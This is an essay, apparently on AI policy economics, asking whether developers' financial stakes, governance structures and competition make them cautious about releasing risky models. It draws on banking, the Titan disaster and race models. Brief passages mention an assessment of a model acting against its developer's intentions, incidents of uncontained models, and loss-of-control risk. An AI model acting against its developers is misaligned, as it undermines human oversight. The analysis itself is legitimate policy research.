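Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, writes that the trust can delay or stop a release, but it could do so only through the directors. It cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. To stop a release that the founders favour, the trustees would have to get four directors to vote for a delay. If the three they elect directly refused, they could replace those three, but the committee could stop the trustees from replacing the seventh. The trustees would have to do all this before the release, and because they do not run the company, they might learn of the danger too late.

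The founders could also respond by dissolving the trust. All seven would have to agree, and they would need a majority vote of shareholders, according to NPR. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees have special Class E shares for such votes, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so their votes might decide a dispute over a release. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees over whether, for example, to hold a model back for two more months of tests. But employees could also side with the trustees, and those who pledged the most shares would have the most Class E votes.

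Neither Anthropic nor the trust has publicly reported the trust blocking a release. The trust may have influenced decisions privately, or the founders may never have proposed a release that the trustees opposed. A former employee quoted by Tangermann doubted that the trust had "any meaningful power".

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public good. Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that this could lead to decisions against their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This status makes it easier for directors to defend a costly delay if shareholders sue. It does much less to force them to delay, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how directors strike the balance, not the people whom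 a release might harm.

So for now, Anthropic's caution depends mostly on its founders. Each owns shares worth more than $20 billion, and they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If the early release in the running example raised the share price by 0.77%, a founder with $20 billion in shares would gain $154 million, keeping about $31 million and giving away the other $123 million. The promise reduces the personal reward for releasing early, but a founder who believes in the charities may value the donated money just as much.

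## How unlikely disasters drop out of the decision

Each of Anthropic's founders would lose billions of dollars in a catastrophe that destroyed the company. That prospect restrains them only if they see the danger before a release and give it enough weight. Someone who thinks a disaster is practically impossible will take the same risks whether they have $20 billion at stake or nothing.

### What an underestimate does to the threshold

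Suppose that a developer in the running example has exactly the right stake. It would lose $8 trillion in the catastrophe, so it intends to wait whenever the risk is above 0.125%. But it believes that the risk is only a tenth of its true value. It therefore releases the model if

*p*/10 < 0.125%, that is, if *p* is below 1.25%,

which is ten times its intended threshold. If the true risk is 1%, the developer puts it at 0.1% and goes ahead, although society's expected loss is eight times its gain.

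If a developer underestimates a risk by some factor, the true risk it will accept rises by the same factor. The table shows the highest true risk at which a developer would still release. The last column is for a developer whose only restraint is lawsuits, which it is certain to lose.

| Developer's estimate | Would lose $8 trillion | Can lose only $1.3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.125% | 0.77% |
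| Half the true risk | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| A tenth of the true risk | 1.25% | 7.7% |
| A hundredth of the true risk | 12.5% | 77% |

Larger penalties are a poor remedy. A developer that treats the risk as a tenth of its actual size would have to face a loss of $80 trillion, five times the total harm, to wait when it should.

Developers can also overestimate the risk, and one that does so tenfold will hold back models that society ought to want. The argument from self-interest is weakened only if errors tend to favour release, and there are several reasons to expect that they do.

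### Why the errors favour release

Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because thousands of houses burn every year. No AI release has yet caused a catastrophe, so developers have no such record to use, and Häggström writes that no reliable probability estimates exist for the release of a new model. Developers have to rely on tests and arguments, and reasonable people can still disagree widely about the risk. Suppose that five experts put the risk of a release at 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.2%, 1% and 5%. A developer with no reason to trust one expert more than another should use the average, about 1.25%, and wait. If it uses the 0.05% estimate instead, it will release the model and probably never see evidence that it was wrong. Even if the most pessimistic expert is right, 19 out of 20 such releases will end without a catastrophe.

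A developer may also leave the risk out of its calculations because it cannot defend any particular figure, while including the $10 billion in extra revenue in its sales forecast. This has the same effect as putting the risk at zero. Society's threshold in the running example is one in 800, far above the extremely small probabilities that some philosophers defend ignoring. Häggström, who wants the companies to stop, hesitates to forbid a one in a million chance of extinction based on an expected-value calculation alone, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Aviation regulators act on risks far smaller than one in 800, and expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

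Uncertainty alone would produce fearful estimates as often as convenient ones. Money can bias estimates toward the convenient ones, even among people who are trying to be accurate. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and colleagues gave students the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident and offered them a bonus for predicting what the judge had awarded. Among students who knew before reading the file which side they would represent in a negotiation, those on the injured man's side predicted an award about $18,600 higher than those on the other side. The gap was about $6,900 among students who learned their side only after reading. Much of the bias therefore arose while students were reading the evidence. The sums at stake were small, so we can't infer from the experiment how biased AI developers are, but developers have far more to gain from a convenient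 conclusion than the students did.

In a company, the same bias could affect how staff treat test results. Suppose a test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time. If the developer runs it once and accepts the result, a dangerous model passes 20% of the time. If the developer instead repeats the test after each alarming result, up to three tests in all, and accepts the first reassuring one, a dangerous model passes 49% of the time, assuming the results are independent. Each repetition may look sensible, since tests do raise false alarms, but repeating only the tests with alarming results creates a bias towards passing the model.

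The people who run AI companies may also be unusually optimistic, since those who thought the technology too dangerous to build had little reason to start a company. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, names overconfidence as one of the distortions in frontier AI, a young industry with many start-ups funded by venture capital. Some developers also believe they are safer than their rivals, which matters most when they compete. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks specialised insurers could correct such errors if governments designed the right insurance mandate. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money. But insurers can also be tempted to underprice risks to win customers, and Trout acknowledges critics' examples of this.

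A record of safe releases makes it easier to stay optimistic. Suppose a developer initially considers a catastrophe risk of 1% per release as likely as one of 0.05%, and then makes 50 releases without a catastrophe. It should lower the probability it assigns to the 1% risk from 50% to 38%. Its average estimate falls from 0.53% to 0.41%, which is still more than three times society's threshold. It would need about 2,400 releases without a catastrophe to rule out a risk above 0.125% with 95% confidence.

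Even that calculation assumes that every release is equally risky, although each new model can usually do more than the last. In 2025, Häggström accepted that companies' safety tests seemed to have worked, in that no released model had caused a society-scale disaster. He thought this was mostly because no model had yet been capable enough to seriously challenge the tests. He also noted that people tend to keep discovering new abilities in a model for many months after its release.

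People can interpret a narrow escape as a warning or as reassurance. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI that came to light within two months in 2026. One engineer might conclude that the company cannot contain its models, and another that its failures do limited damage. Avoiding disaster does not always make a company complacent, since OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of these incidents.

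Timing can also favour release. Revenue starts within weeks, but the harm may take years, for instance if criminals need time to work out how to use a model whose weights they have downloaded. If investors discount the future by 20% a year, a loss five years away counts for only 40% of its value. A developer with the right stake would then release at risks up to 0.31% instead of 0.125%. That is a smaller distortion than a tenfold underestimate, but a manager who expects to have sold their shares and left within five years may not count the loss at all.

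In theory, the stock market makes executives take unlikely disasters into account. If investors foresee the harm, the share price falls as soon as the company takes the risk, and an executive who owns shares loses money immediately. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) makes this argument about banks. It adds that this could fail if investors care too much about short-term results, because a chief executive may then feel compelled to keep the bank growing to avoid losing the job. A share price can reflect only the dangers that investors see, and they usually know less about an unreleased model than its developer does.

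### Bank chief executives in 2008

The 2008 financial crisis is the best test from another industry of whether a large personal stake makes executives careful about a rare disaster. Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied 95 American banks and other financial companies to see whether those whose chief executives had more to lose came through the crisis better. They compared each chief executive's holdings of shares and options at the end of 2006 with how the company's shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008.

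The median chief executive had $35.6 million invested in their own bank, and the median stake was about eight times a year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns had more than $1 billion at stake and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers had $911.5 million, and both banks collapsed in 2008.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz's main measure was how many dollars the chief executive gained when the bank's share price rose by 1%. Banks where this figure was higher did worse, after allowing for differences in size, earlier returns and market valuation. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between banks, went with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity, a measure of profit, 10.5 points lower. The percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned had no statistically significant relation to share returns, and neither did options or cash bonuses once the other differences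 were taken into account. The main result held when Fahlenbrach and Stulz left out investment banks, so Cayne's and Fuld's banks do not explain it.

If the chief executives had seen the crash coming, they could have sold their shares, but more than three-quarters reported no sales. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for contracts that would have protected the executives against a fall in the share price and found none. The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares, about half of what those shares had been worth, and the median loss was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders and for themselves.

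Other economists suspect that the executives had less to lose than this suggests. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) describe the opposing view that pay schemes encouraged excessive risks, which benefited executives at the expense of long-term shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman about $1 billion, so they could lose a further fortune and still be rich.

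Both explanations give reason to doubt that AI developers' stakes will make them cautious enough. If Fahlenbrach and Stulz are right, executives can have a great deal to lose and still misjudge the danger. If their critics are right, the size of an executive's shareholding doesn't show how much money the executive has already secured. Founders and employees of AI companies have begun to sell shares too.

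Larger stakes may not have caused the banks' worse results, since bold people may both accumulate more shares and take more risks. Nearly all the chief executives had a lot to lose, so the study cannot show how banks would have fared under people with nothing at stake. It also measures how well executives' interests matched those of shareholders, who can profit from risks that endanger depositors and taxpayers. The same conflict exists in AI, where shareholders would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. AI developers are also worse placed than the banks because they have nothing like the banks' decades of records on borrowers who failed to repay.

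In October 2008 Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, for 18 years, told a congressional committee that he had "made a mistake" in presuming that self-interest made banks the best protectors of their own shareholders. According to the U.S. Congress record of the hearing, he said he was in a "state of shocked disbelief". In his experience, banks' loan officers had known far more about the risks of their lending than even the best regulators did. Sacks makes a similar assumption when he leaves the judgement to AI developers because he cannot see what they see in the lab. Greenspan may have been right about how much the loan officers knew, but their knowledge did not save the banks.

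Greenspan blamed the crisis partly on risk models that used data from only the previous two decades, "a period of euphoria". Few borrowers defaulted while house prices were rising, so risky mortgages looked safe. He also blamed lenders who sold their mortgages so quickly that they never put their shareholders' money at risk and had no reason to check the borrowers. To restore the missing stake, he proposed making the companies that packaged mortgages into securities keep a meaningful share of those securities. But the buyers did have their own money at risk, and Greenspan said that the most sophisticated investors in the world had wrongly regarded the securities as a bargain. His own faith in markets had also rested on past success. He told the committee that he had seen markets work "exceptionally well" for 40 years or more.

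### The *Titan* submersible

Stockton Rush, who ran OceanGate, had more at stake than a bank's chief executive, who could lose money and a job. His company took passengers down to the wreck of the *Titanic*, and he risked his life by piloting its submersible, *Titan*, himself. In June 2023 the hull imploded during a dive, killing Rush and the four other people aboard.

The deaths were preventable, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). Investigators put most of the blame on the way OceanGate designed, certified, maintained and inspected the vessel. The company knew of anomalies in the hull after its 2022 expedition but failed to investigate them properly. That year, *Titan*'s system for monitoring the hull during dives recorded data that OceanGate should have analysed and acted on, but the company did nothing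 about it. OceanGate also carried out no preventive maintenance and stored the vessel improperly until the next season.

Rush had set all the monitoring system's alert thresholds himself and refused to install an audible alarm, The Jerusalem Post reports from the investigation. OceanGate's former director of marine operations, David Lochridge, testified that the company fired him after he raised concerns. *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) reports that others repeatedly warned Rush about the danger.

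Nobody can know what Rush believed, but he had the usual reasons for optimism. *Titan* had already reached the *Titanic* more than a dozen times. Grounding it would have cost the company money immediately, while the hull might have survived another dive. Rush wanted to keep diving, and he also decided which readings should count as a warning. OceanGate did not examine its own data, whereas the physicists at Trinity at least had colleagues check the calculation.

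The *Titan* disaster shows that risking one's own life does not guarantee caution. It doesn't show how often caution fails, because the case is famous only because it ended in disaster. In 2018 dozens of people in the same business signed a letter urging OceanGate to submit the vessel to independent certification, which suggests that most people who understood the danger took it seriously. OceanGate was also a small company under one man's control, while a leading AI developer has thousands of employees, as well as directors and outside testers, who might object. But they can prevent the same mistake only if the people in charge act on what they report. The Coast Guard listed OceanGate's toxic workplace culture among the causes of the disaster.

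### What AI developers say and what they spend

Unlike the bankers, several leaders in AI say openly that they expect serious danger. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and in 2023 Amodei put existential risk at 10% to 25%. According to Hindustan Times, Altman has said that even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade would be "unacceptable".

Their spending on safety looks modest beside these figures. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. In the draft prospectus that described the returns on this work as unclear, the company also called the work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, but it did not say how much it spends on safety.

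The remark about returns points to a problem any manager would face. If Anthropic moves some computing power from safety to a new model, it can estimate the extra revenue, but nobody can confidently estimate how much the move would raise the probability of a catastrophe. A manager who has to justify each part of the budget will therefore find the new model easier to defend. But a prospectus is about money, so Anthropic may have meant only that it could not promise investors a profit from safety work. That would tell us little about whether the company thinks the work is worthwhile.

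The 6% figure is a poor measure of a company's concern about safety. It covers one week, which may not be typical, and no one knows what the right share would be. Training large models uses so much computing power that even a generous amount for safety could be a small share of the total. Some safety work, such as planning a test or examining how a model reached an answer, needs skilled people more than computers. Other research makes a model both safer and more useful, so the figure depends on how the company classifies it. A shortage of computing power can hold safety work back, as the head of OpenAI's Superalignment team complained. But a company could use 30% of its computing power for safety and still release a model it should have held back, or delay a release while using only 3%.

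A more basic reply is that people who talk publicly about extinction are not ignoring it. Häggström agrees that ignorance cannot explain their conduct. He suggests they may believe that someone else would build the technology anyway, or that humanity is better off if their own company builds it first. He also suspects that they are influenced by a "we can handle it" culture inside the companies and by ordinary commercial pressure.

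Someone with that kind of confidence can fear AI in general and still expect the next release to be safe. Hubinger's figure covers everything all developers might do in ten years, but a company decides about one model at a time. Suppose a 10% risk of extinction is spread evenly over 100 major releases. Each release then carries a risk of about 0.1%, which is slightly below society's threshold in the running example and may not seem to justify a six-month delay. A leader who judges each release this way can approve all of them while being sincerely alarmed by the total risk. But the threshold assumes a catastrophe that costs $16 trillion. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost 5,000 times as much.

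Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the companies' calls for caution seemed designed to win over investors before the companies sold shares. If he is right, the people making release decisions may privately use much lower estimates of the risk than they quote in public. Hubinger's estimate is harder to dismiss as marketing, because he also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

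Developers rarely publish a numerical probability that a particular model will lead to catastrophe. In 2025 Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions, and called that risk "very low, but not completely negligible". That description could fit a risk of one in 500 or one in a million. In the running example, society should wait if the risk is one in 500 and release the model if it is one in a million.

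## Competition between developers

A developer may judge a risk correctly and have enough at stake to want to hold a model back, yet still release it because it expects a rival to go ahead. Barnett doubts that this happens much and attributes apparent racing to developers' different estimates of the risk. But developers who agree about the risk can also race if each fears it would lose out by waiting alone.

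### What it takes for two rivals to wait

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, describe how a "race to the bottom" on safety could start. One company cuts its testing to get ahead, and its rivals cut theirs to keep up. The companies end up in much the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. Askell and her co-authors suggest that drug companies, which also gain by being early, avoid such a race mainly because regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the maker.

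Five conditions make it more likely that two companies will both take care:

- **High trust:** each is confident that the other will take care.
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both take care.
- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it takes care and its rival does not.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by cutting corners while its rival takes care.
- **Shared downside:** both lose a lot if neither takes care.

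A version of the running example with two developers shows how these conditions interact. Each developer is worth $1.3 trillion and can release a model now or wait six months. If only one releases now, it gains $10 billion and the other loses $20 billion as customers, investors and staff leave. If both release now, these gains and losses cancel out. Each early release also adds a probability *p* of a catastrophe that would wipe out both companies. The table gives one developer's expected gain or loss, in billions of dollars.

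| Risk added by each release | Both wait | It releases alone | It waits alone | Both release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | +3.5 | −26.5 | −13 |
| 1% | 0 | −3 | −33 | −26 |
| 2% | 0 | −16 | −46 | −52 |

At a risk of 0.5%, a developer does better by releasing, whether or not its rival releases. Both therefore release, and each expects to lose $13 billion that it would have kept if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

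At 1%, a developer does best by matching its rival's decision to wait or release, which makes this a coordination problem. It should wait only if it is at least 70% confident that the rival will too. If being left behind cost $14 billion instead of $20 billion, 25% confidence would be enough, so a smaller potential loss can make up for a lack of trust.

The prisoner's dilemma becomes the coordination problem at a risk of 0.77% (10/1,300), and the coordination problem ends at 1.54% (20/1,300). At 2%, waiting is better whatever the rival does. A developer without competitors would wait at any risk above 0.77%, so in this example the fear of being left behind can double the risk a developer will accept.

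Sharing in the losses from a catastrophe restrains a developer less than one might expect. At a risk of 1%, a developer that waits while its rival releases still expects to lose $13 billion from the catastrophe its rival might cause. Waiting does not prevent that loss, so the prospect of sharing in a catastrophe discourages the developer from releasing only to the extent that its own release would add to the risk.

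Real companies make such decisions repeatedly, which helps because each can reward or punish the other's last choice. Askell and colleagues also concede that being first may be worth little in AI, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. A company that gains less from speed has less reason to skimp on safety.

### A race in which teams choose how careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also feel enmity *e* towards one another, which ranges from 0, where they do not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success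 is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the winner gets the prize only if its AI works. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

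*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. The table shows the results of this formula, and of the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, for a race in which μ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
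| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always increases the danger, and more teams usually do. Information about the teams' abilities increases it too, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take fewer precautions. When everyone's ability is known, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If its lead grows to 1, it takes every precaution.

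The model partly supports the argument from self-interest. Enmity is a team's loss if a rival wins divided by its loss in a disaster, both compared with winning, so it falls as the disaster gets worse. If winning is worth 10 to a team, losing 0 and a disaster −10, enmity is 10/20, or 0.5. If the disaster is worth −90, enmity is only 0.1, and five uninformed teams would take every precaution instead of running a 20% risk. Fear of a shared disaster restrains the teams in this model because each can reduce the risk by being more careful.

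### Why a worse catastrophe might not slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion with a model of a preemption race, in which each side gains by moving before the other. Two parties can deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost *I*, and with probability π the system is safe and creates a value *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

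Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A party moves first once leading pays better than following. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines and cancels out. What remains is the trigger for moving first:

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

*D* has dropped out, so the trigger is the same however terrible the catastrophe would be. But moving first is profitable in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero:

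*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π).

Suppose that *I* is 1, the follower gets nothing, and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. The last column of the table is for a planner who counts both parties' losses.

| Cost of the catastrophe to each party (*D*) | A party moves first above | Moving first breaks even at | A planner would deploy above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.11 | 12.2 | 23.3 |
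| 1,000 | 1.11 | 112 | 223 |

If *V* is 5 and *D* is 100, the leader expects to lose 6.5 and the follower 10. Each party would rather lose 6.5, so they race to do something that both expect to regret. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". It widens as *D* grows, because the break-even value rises while the trigger stays put. (Tan's Proposition 3 has the sign reversed. The gap that widens is the break-even value minus the trigger.)

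If Tan is right, competition most weakens the part of the argument that Barnett relies on. An executive who expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model cannot save their own life by waiting, or spare the industry the rules that would follow an accident. But lawsuits and fines fall mainly on the company responsible, so a company can still avoid most of them by waiting. If the leader alone had to pay an extra 50 after a catastrophe, the trigger in the example would rise from 1.11 to 6.7.

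Tan would therefore make developers deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The penalty would have to be twice *D* to raise the trigger to the planner's level, which he admits nobody could afford. He also considers sharing the prize, but the follower would need almost 48% of the value when *D* is 100.

Prize-sharing matters because the follower already gets a lot of the value in ordinary AI releases. A company whose rival releases a better chatbot keeps many of its customers and can respond with a better model of its own. If the follower could expect 45% of the value, the trigger would be 11.1, ten times as high as when the winner takes everything. Tan's numbers therefore fit a contest for permanent dominance much better than the release of another commercial model.

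### Believing oneself the safer developer

Some developers say they must stay at the frontier because others would be less careful. Tan attributes versions of this reasoning to Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who founded xAI. If a developer believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, the advantage of leading when the winner takes everything becomes

π(self)*V* − *I* + *D*(π(self) − π(rival)).

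Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It is the harm the developer thinks it prevents by deploying first, and it grows with *D*. Suppose a developer puts its own chance of success at 90% and its rival's at 89%. If *D* is 100, the premium is 1, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy even if the system had no commercial value. If *D* is 1,000, the premium is 10, so under these assumptions the people who fear a catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry.

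The reasoning holds if one developer really is safer and somebody is bound to deploy, because everyone is then better off when the safer one does it. But two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. A difference of one percentage point is also far too small to measure, so ordinary overconfidence could easily make a developer believe it has that advantage.

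The premium also depends on the first system keeping the second one off the market, and commercial releases do not do that. Suppose a developer releases a model with a 1% risk of catastrophe to get ahead of a rival whose model carries a 2% risk. If the rival releases anyway, the public faces a risk of about 3%. The developer could still argue that its lead lets it influence the industry's standards, but it has to show that this influence reduces the risk by more than its own release adds.

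### When the rival might wait too

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one party waits, the other will deploy. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds its fire can expect to survive. There, the size of the catastrophe does deter a first strike. AI developers may be somewhere in between. If the rival deploys with probability *r* when a developer waits, and otherwise nobody deploys, the trigger in the winner-takes-all case becomes

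*V* > (*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − π)*D*) / π.

| Chance that the rival deploys if the developer waits | Trigger when *D* is 100 | Trigger when *D* is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 56.7 |
| 0% | 12.2 | 112 |

Even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back raises the trigger elevenfold when *D* is 1,000. Fear of a shared catastrophe therefore encourages caution unless a developer is practically certain that its own restraint would change nothing.

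*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Neither is assumed to be certain that the other will speed up. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived harm of rushing, both tend to speed up. If the harm is greater, they may still speed up, but an agreement to go slowly becomes more stable because neither gains by breaking it. Tan replies that this describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his model describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted.

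Even if that reply is right, expectations matter. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accordingly describe the race between states to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence is powerful enough to race for should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous, through war or loss of control, so each side should prefer mutual restraint to winning. In the two-developer example, they think the players are at 1%, not 0.5%. Both works are about governments, which can negotiate treaties and inspect each other's facilities. Companies cannot easily do either, though a government could do so for them.

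The race to build the atomic bomb shows how badly a competitor can misjudge its rival. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls that Compton first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, but was later willing to proceed if the chance of that was below about three in a million. Germany had decided against a full bomb programme, and its armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that Hitler disliked the idea of a chain reaction that might consume the earth. Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test, but the Americans went ahead because they were still at war with Japan.

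Enough risk can also stop a race in a model of competing companies. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two firms that can each release early or run private tests and release later. The firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market. An early release reveals whether the technology is safe, and a firm withdraws the technology if it is unsafe.

When the technology is fairly likely to be safe, both firms may release it earlier than would maximize their combined profits. If the risk is higher, they may release too little, because each hopes to learn from the other's experience. If it is higher still, neither releases early, with or without competition. The same level of risk can sometimes lead the firms either to rush or to hold back, and when they rush, it is only because each fears missing out.

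In Choi and colleagues' model, danger can deter firms because each is liable for part of the harm its own product causes. In Tan's model, by contrast, each party suffers the same loss whoever causes it. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage, which fits an AI model sold as a service but not one with open weights.

### The least cautious competitor

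When several developers compete, the one most willing to gamble may determine how careful the others are. In Polborn's model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but a catastrophe happens if anyone goes beyond some unknown limit. Only the loosest restrictions affect the risk, so a player with tighter ones gives up power without making anybody safer. All players therefore end up with the same restrictions, and the most reckless player's preferences determine how loose they are.

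How much a developer loses by being more careful depends on how strongly a small advantage affects who wins. Suppose that one of two players has a technology 80% as strong as the other's. If chances of winning are proportional to strength, the weaker player wins 44% of the time. If they are proportional to strength raised to the tenth power, it wins less than 10% of the time. Polborn shows that if small advantages are decisive enough, everyone abandons all restrictions, even if they care far more about surviving than winning.

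He also finds that two competitors can be more dangerous than ten. If chances of winning are proportional to power, a 1% increase in power raises a player's chance by 0.25 percentage points when two equal players compete, but by only 0.09 when ten do. Armstrong and colleagues usually find the opposite, because a team with many rivals is unlikely to win and so worries less about the disaster it would cause if it did. The models therefore leave it unclear whether having fewer leading developers would be safer, but in each of them any competition for a large prize can be more dangerous than none.

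Polborn's result depends on the players' technologies sharing an unknown limit. If one developer's model were dangerous for reasons specific to that model, a careful rival would still reduce the total risk by keeping its own model safe.

### When customers pay for safety

Competition can also make companies more careful. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies businesses that build services on one provider's language model, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency with a more reliable chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its competitors. Competing agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profits.

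The company that supplies the underlying model may still spend too little on safety, because its safety work benefits every travel agency but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. Tsoy's results offer some support for Anthropic's claim that the market rewards reliable systems, at least where customers suffer from the failures and can tell which product is better. He explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, which a travel agency has little reason to pay to reduce.

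### Safety plans that depend on rivals

Developers' safety plans now make some allowance for what competitors do. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

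This is close to Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a leader that knows its rivals' abilities will take only as much care as its lead allows. The promise also lapses when the race is tight, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The old promise may not have constrained Anthropic much more, since the company was free to change it and did so before it had to pause. But an unconditional promise at least gave rivals some reason to expect restraint, which made it less risky for them to be careful too.

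OpenAI's April 2025 safety plan lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

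The last condition should prevent two companies with the same clause from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, since each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. It offers less protection against a careless third company. Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60% and still be more careful than the rival. It may do so only if it judges that the change would make the world hardly any more dangerous, but a company losing customers to the rival has a motive to reach that conclusion.

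In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Askell and colleagues cite this as a response to the danger of racing. Rivals would have less reason to hurry if they believed the promise. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify and when they are close enough, so no rival can count on its help.

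Ordinary commercial competition makes it hard for a developer to wait, even without a final prize to win. If rivals release a better model every two months, a developer that waits six months will be three models behind. Anthropic told investors that overlapping releases are inherent to staying at the frontier, which suggests that it does not expect to stop for long on its own.

### Calls to slow down together

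Several developers have asked for a way to slow down together. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026, the first leading developer to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An open letter from AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July with more than 1,200 signatures. The signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among others, urge the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. They say that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

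The letter counts against Barnett's view that racing reflects disagreement about the risk. Employees of rival companies agree that the danger justifies a slower pace, yet the companies keep racing. Still, only some of the staff signed. A company also gives up nothing by asking for an agreement that may never come, and the request gives it an excuse to continue in the meantime.

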